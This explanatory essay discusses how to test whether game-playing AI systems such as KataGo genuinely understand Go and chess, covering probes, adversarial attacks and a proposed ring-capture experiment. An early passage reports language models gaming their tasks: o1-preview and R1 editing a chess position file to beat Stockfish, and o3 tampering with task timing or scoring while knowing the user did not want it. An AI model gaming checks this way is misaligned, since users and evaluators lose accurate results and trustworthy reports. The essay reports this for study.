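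The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin, but pursuing either of two goals earned it in every training level. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels largely fixed this. An agent is less likely to learn the wrong goal in Go, because self-play produces some games in which an agent pursuing any goal other than winning, such as capturing as many stones as possible, would lose to one that was trying to win.

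Language models can fail in another way, because they can often act outside the game. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave several models access to a computer and told them to beat Stockfish at chess. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, tried to edit the file that stored the position to give themselves a winning one. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did this without prompting, while some older models did it only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

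Ignorance of chess does not easily explain this tampering. A model has to know what a winning position looks like to write one into the file. In one case, o1-preview noted in its written reasoning that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly, so it could evidently tell the two apart. Still, the instruction was ambiguous. A person who received it in a computer security exercise might reasonably conclude that editing the file was allowed, so some of the tampering may have come from misreading what the researchers wanted.

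A later result makes misreading less likely as a general explanation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the timing or scoring of programming tasks. When METR asked o3 whether the user had wanted this, it answered no. That answer could be rote, like the memorised caption of Hills's pupil, and o3 may not have considered the question while it worked. But if a model takes a shortcut it knows is unwanted, it understands what the user wants and lacks the motive to comply.

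The same distinction is hard to apply to AlphaZero, which can output only legal moves. The fact that it never breaks the rules is therefore no evidence that it understands why players follow them.

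## How can one test whether an agent understands a game?

A test of understanding should start from a claim narrow enough to be false. "KataGo understands Go" is too broad, because defenders can cite its wins while critics cite the rings it loses. The claim should specify the concept, the kind of position, and the system (either the bare network or the network with a stated number of visits). One such claim is that KataGo, with 4,096 visits a move, judges rings as accurately as other groups of the same size. The tester should also decide in advance how large a gap in accuracy would refute the claim, because a defender can explain away almost any error afterwards.

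### Experience and built-in knowledge

A high rating can't serve as the test. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using a general ability that could have been applied to other things. A program may have become just as strong by a method that is useless for anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience, its prior knowledge and how unfamiliar the new tasks are.

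A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games, and KataGo's public run has produced nearly 600 times as many. KataGo also has help, because its input includes how ladders turn out.

But intelligence in Chollet's sense isn't quite the same as understanding. A pupil who needs a thousand diagrams to learn what an eye is in Go may still come to understand eyes perfectly well. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

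Chollet's argument still matters for choosing test positions. A correct answer is weak evidence of understanding if training or a programmer supplied it, so the tester needs to know what the agent trained on and what its input contains. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes evaluating machines on an open-ended range of human games, which should make it harder to train or program the needed skills in advance. Such an evaluation would measure general ability rather than understanding of any one game.

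### When a test made for people works on a machine

Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this idea precise. Let f be one interpretation of a concept, so that f(x) is 1 if x counts as a correct use of the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is the smallest set for which

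f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*, for every f in F.

Suppose beginners at Go misunderstand capture in only two ways. Some count diagonal neighbours as liberties, and others think each stone in a group needs its own liberty. Two diagrams, each designed to catch one of these mistakes, then form a keystone, and any person who gets both right understands capture. A network that counts a ring's liberties twice would also get both right, because its mistake is not one that beginners make. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages.

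One study tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, its error rate in recognising examples of it was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as tossing a coin, or about 28% of answers wrong. The rate was 0.40 both for writing new examples and for editing existing ones.

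These models are now old. A more lasting weakness is that the study's argument depends on what people get wrong, but the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They relied on examples of mistakes they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. But a student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might still fail to spot it in a stranger's forum post. A test of a game-playing agent should therefore include both human players and positions chosen to expose mistakes that people don't make.

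Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate session, judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.64 on the same scale, and o3-mini's was 0.03. This test doesn't require a comparison with humans, and it would suit a language model that plays Go. The model could draw a living group and, in a separate session, say whether the group is alive.

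### Eight tests and their common errors

No single test is enough, because each has a familiar way of going wrong.

| Test | A pass supports | A failure supports | Commonest false pass | Commonest false failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding with a control | The network holds the information in a readable form | It doesn't hold it in that form | The probe reads something correlated with the concept | The tester chose the wrong labels |
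| Forced use | The agent can act on the concept when the game depends on it | It can't do so in these positions | Search finds the move without the concept | The position has another winning move |
| Intervention | The agent's choices depend on this information | The information is idle | The edit disrupts the network in a way that looks right | Another mechanism compensates |
| Consistency | Irrelevant differences don't affect its judgement | At least one of its judgements is wrong | It makes the same mistake twice | The difference was relevant |
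| Changed rules | The skill extends beyond familiar conditions | The skill depends on them | Training included the change | The new task is harder |
| Exact play | Its choices are correct across the tested set | It lacks an exact method | Most moves in the set are correct | The set demands more precision than the concept does |
| Adversarial search | This much searching finds no weakness | An opponent can reach a blind spot | The search stops too early | The adversary is simply a better player |
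| Teaching or explanation | Others can use what the agent knows | The tester found nothing others can use | Learners work out the idea themselves | The examples were badly chosen |

The tests come in this order for practical reasons. Decoding gives the tester something to edit in the intervention, and any weakness an adversary finds provides new positions for the earlier tests. A failure at one stage shouldn't end the procedure, because in Hex the agent used some concepts before probes could detect them clearly.

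The tests are more informative together. If decoding succeeds but the agent fails the forced-use test, it may hold information that it doesn't use. If the full agent passes the forced-use test but the network alone, without search, fails it, search is making up for something the network lacks.

### Proposals from 2026

Few studies test understanding directly. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, found that 12 of 24 studies of neural agents measured playing strength and nine measured how closely the agent resembled human players. It found that tests of explanations were still rare.

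*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) has one of the better designs. In Go, atari is a threat to capture a group by leaving it with one liberty, and a move is sente if the opponent has to answer it. The paper uses 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone. In the first position, a certain move gives atari and is about as good as a large move elsewhere. In the second, the group has an extra liberty, so the same move threatens nothing and is a bad mistake. Another 500 positions contain an atari that the opponent should ignore.

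They tried this on a small version of LoGos, the language model that plays Go, after further training on Go terms, win rates and commentary. It labelled the move correctly in both positions of a pair only 14.6% of the time, while random guessing would achieve 25%. LoGos did worse because it gave both positions the same label in 84% of pairs, which suggests that it recognised the look of an atari without counting the liberties.

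The results for choosing moves are less reliable. Chen and colleagues counted a preference only when LoGos gave one move a chance of winning above 50% and the other a chance below 50%. In the second position of each pair, LoGos showed a preference only 8.7% of the time, and it preferred the better move in 19.5% of those cases. It favoured the useless move more often when it had called that move atari, but the researchers didn't test whether the label caused the preference.

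*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) proposes a longer test in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. A language model must win an endgame against a defending engine within 40 moves, counting both sides. In one setting it sees the board after every move, and in the other it sees the board once and must then keep track of it. A model that wins only in the first setting probably knows how to win but loses track of the pieces. The comparison is imperfect because the two settings also use different instructions.

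### Why random positions miss blind spots

Suppose an agent misjudges a class of positions that turns up once in a million ordinary positions. The chance that 3,000 random positions include none of them is

(1 − 0.000001)^3,000 ≈ 0.997

so the agent would pass the test with a probability of about 99.7%. Even a million random positions would miss the class 37% of the time.

If n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". If the true rate is p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore produce no failures less than one time in 20. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is one in 1,000, which is a thousand times the actual rate in the example. A bound of one in a million would take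 three million tests without a failure, each from a different game, because positions from the same game are too alike to count as independent.

Training has a similar problem. In 106 million games of 250 moves each, a one-in-a-million class of positions would appear about 26,500 times. That is many examples, but they would make up only a millionth of KataGo's training and so would have had very little influence on the network.

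The bound also applies only to positions drawn in the same way as the test positions, and an opponent can steer the game toward other positions. Wang and colleagues looked at ten games that their adversary lost to KataGo, and even in those the adversary had built a ring or come within one stone of completing one. A position that is extremely rare in ordinary play can therefore occur in practically every game against an opponent that aims for it.

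A clean result against one adversary can mislead, because the adversary may win after further training. In the researchers' later tests, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions and used search. By the rule of three, the adversary's true win rate was probably below 0.75%, but that bound applied only before further training. After the researchers trained it further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

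An adversary's results give only a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could win against it than against a perfect player. If the adversary finds nothing, the tester should report how much computing was used to look for an attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* measures robustness partly by the computing needed to train a successful attack and partly by how well the agent can overcome the attack with more search.

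### A worked design: can the opponent capture the ring?

A proposed experiment, which no one has reported running, would test whether KataGo predicts if White can capture a closed black ring as accurately as it predicts the outcome of the same fight when the ring has a gap. The tester should check this separately for the network alone, with 512 search visits, and with 4,096.

The positions come in 1,000 families, five for each of 200 ring outlines. In the simplest kind, White has a living group inside the ring and another group around it. Neither the ring nor the surrounding group has an eye, they share no liberties, and it is Black's turn. If the surrounding group has five liberties, the result depends on how many the ring has:

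- With six, Black can play elsewhere and still win the race.
- With five, Black has to attack at once.
- With four, the ring is lost.

Each family includes all three cases, once with a closed ring and once with a gap, for a total of 6,000 positions. Wang and colleagues opened one of their rings by changing the colour of a single stone. This can work at a corner of the ring where stones occupy all the neighbouring points. The ends of the ring then meet only diagonally, White's inner and outer groups still don't connect, and nobody gains or loses a liberty.

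The surrounding group should have five to nine liberties, with the ring's count adjusted to match, so that a probe can't succeed just by reading the ring's count. KataGo's input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, but the ring always has at least four, so the probe can't get the answer from that input either.

Counting is enough to label the simplest families. Rings with eyes and fights against the inner group need an exact solver, and strong players should check a sample. Chen and colleagues used KataGo's evaluations as the correct answers, which is reasonable for ordinary ataris but would be circular here. KataGo has also trained on similar examples, which Wu wrote to contrast the same ring with different numbers of liberties. The tester should therefore use new outlines and also run a KataGo network from before that training.

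In the table, KataGo's "verdict" is its forecast of who will own the ring's points.

| Test | Positions and controls | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Train a probe on 600 families and test it on 400; repeat with random labels and with an untrained network | 90% correct on closed rings, and 20 points above both controls |
| Forced use | 400 families; Black must save the ring in one position and play elsewhere in the other | Both moves correct in 90% of families |
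| Intervention | 200 families; shift the activations from "safe" to "lost" along the probe's direction, and by the same amount in random directions | The verdict changes in 80% of families, and in at most 10% with random shifts |
| Consistency | 400 families; compare closed and open rings, and turn and reflect the board | The same verdict in 95% of comparisons |
| Changed rules | The same fights on boards of unusual shape, such as 11 by 17 | Accuracy at most 5 points lower |
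| Exact play | 400 families for verdicts; 300 games against a solver, with everything but the ring fight settled | Closed rings at most 5 points worse than open ones; no losses in the games |
| Adversarial search | Three new adversaries, with 300 games against each | No wins for an adversary that amateurs can beat |
| Explanation | 100 amateurs predict KataGo's verdicts on 40 new rings; half of them read an explanation first | Readers score 10 points higher |

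The main comparison is the accuracy of the verdicts, which the tester should score in pairs. KataGo gets a pair right only if it calls the ring safe when Black can barely save it and lost when Black is one liberty short. An agent that called every ring safe would get half the positions right but none of the pairs. If KataGo got 95% of pairs right with both kinds of ring, the tester could measure the difference to within about 3 points with 400 families. The claim passes if the whole range of error is below a 5-point drop and fails if the whole range is above it. If the range includes 5 points, the tester needs more families.

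A forced-use test must include positions where Black should play elsewhere instead of defending. Otherwise, an agent that defends too often, as one early version of KataGo did, would pass it.

As a control for the probe, each ring outline gets a random label that stays the same in the training and test positions. Hewitt and Liang used such a control to choose the size of their probes. Cutting a neural probe from 1,000 hidden units to ten lowered its score on the random labels by about 12 points, but its score on the real task by only 0.1. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* instead made its control boards by applying one fixed random rearrangement to the cells of every Hex board. That works less well in Go because it would leave some stones without liberties, which can't happen in a legal position.

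Wang and colleagues linked some channels in layer 26 to the error. The tester could also copy those channels' values from the open version of a position into the closed one. If KataGo then evaluated the closed position correctly, the channels would be part of the cause of the error.

By default, KataGo averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board. The consistency test requires turning this off, because averaging would hide most disagreements between the policies for different copies.

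Adversarial search takes by far the most computing. If each of the three adversaries gets 25% of the computing used to train the May 2024 network, together they would take about 31,000 days on a V100 graphics processor. That share is close to the most that earlier attacks on defended versions of KataGo needed. At least one adversary should start from a version that hasn't yet learned to build rings. Partway through its training, Wang and colleagues' adversary was winning by capturing large groups with few liberties, most of which were not rings. If that weakness is still there, KataGo may misjudge large groups in general, and this would show up as errors on the open rings too.

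Wu's idea that the network overcounts a ring's liberties is a good candidate for the explanation test. If the idea is right, people who have read it should be able to predict both KataGo's mistakes and its correct verdicts. With 50 people in each group and scores that typically vary by 15 points, the test would detect a true 10-point advantage about nine times in ten.

Another 50 club players should judge a sample of the pairs themselves. If they also did much worse on closed rings, people would share KataGo's error, and the error would be weaker evidence of potemkin understanding.

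A final experiment could apply Chollet's measure by training copies of KataGo on 10, 30 and 100 ring outlines and testing each copy on outlines it hadn't seen. A person needs one sentence of explanation and perhaps a diagram to learn the rule. If a copy handled new outlines well after training on ten, it would have learned something close to the rule, but if it improved only on the outlines it had practised, it would have learned just those shapes.
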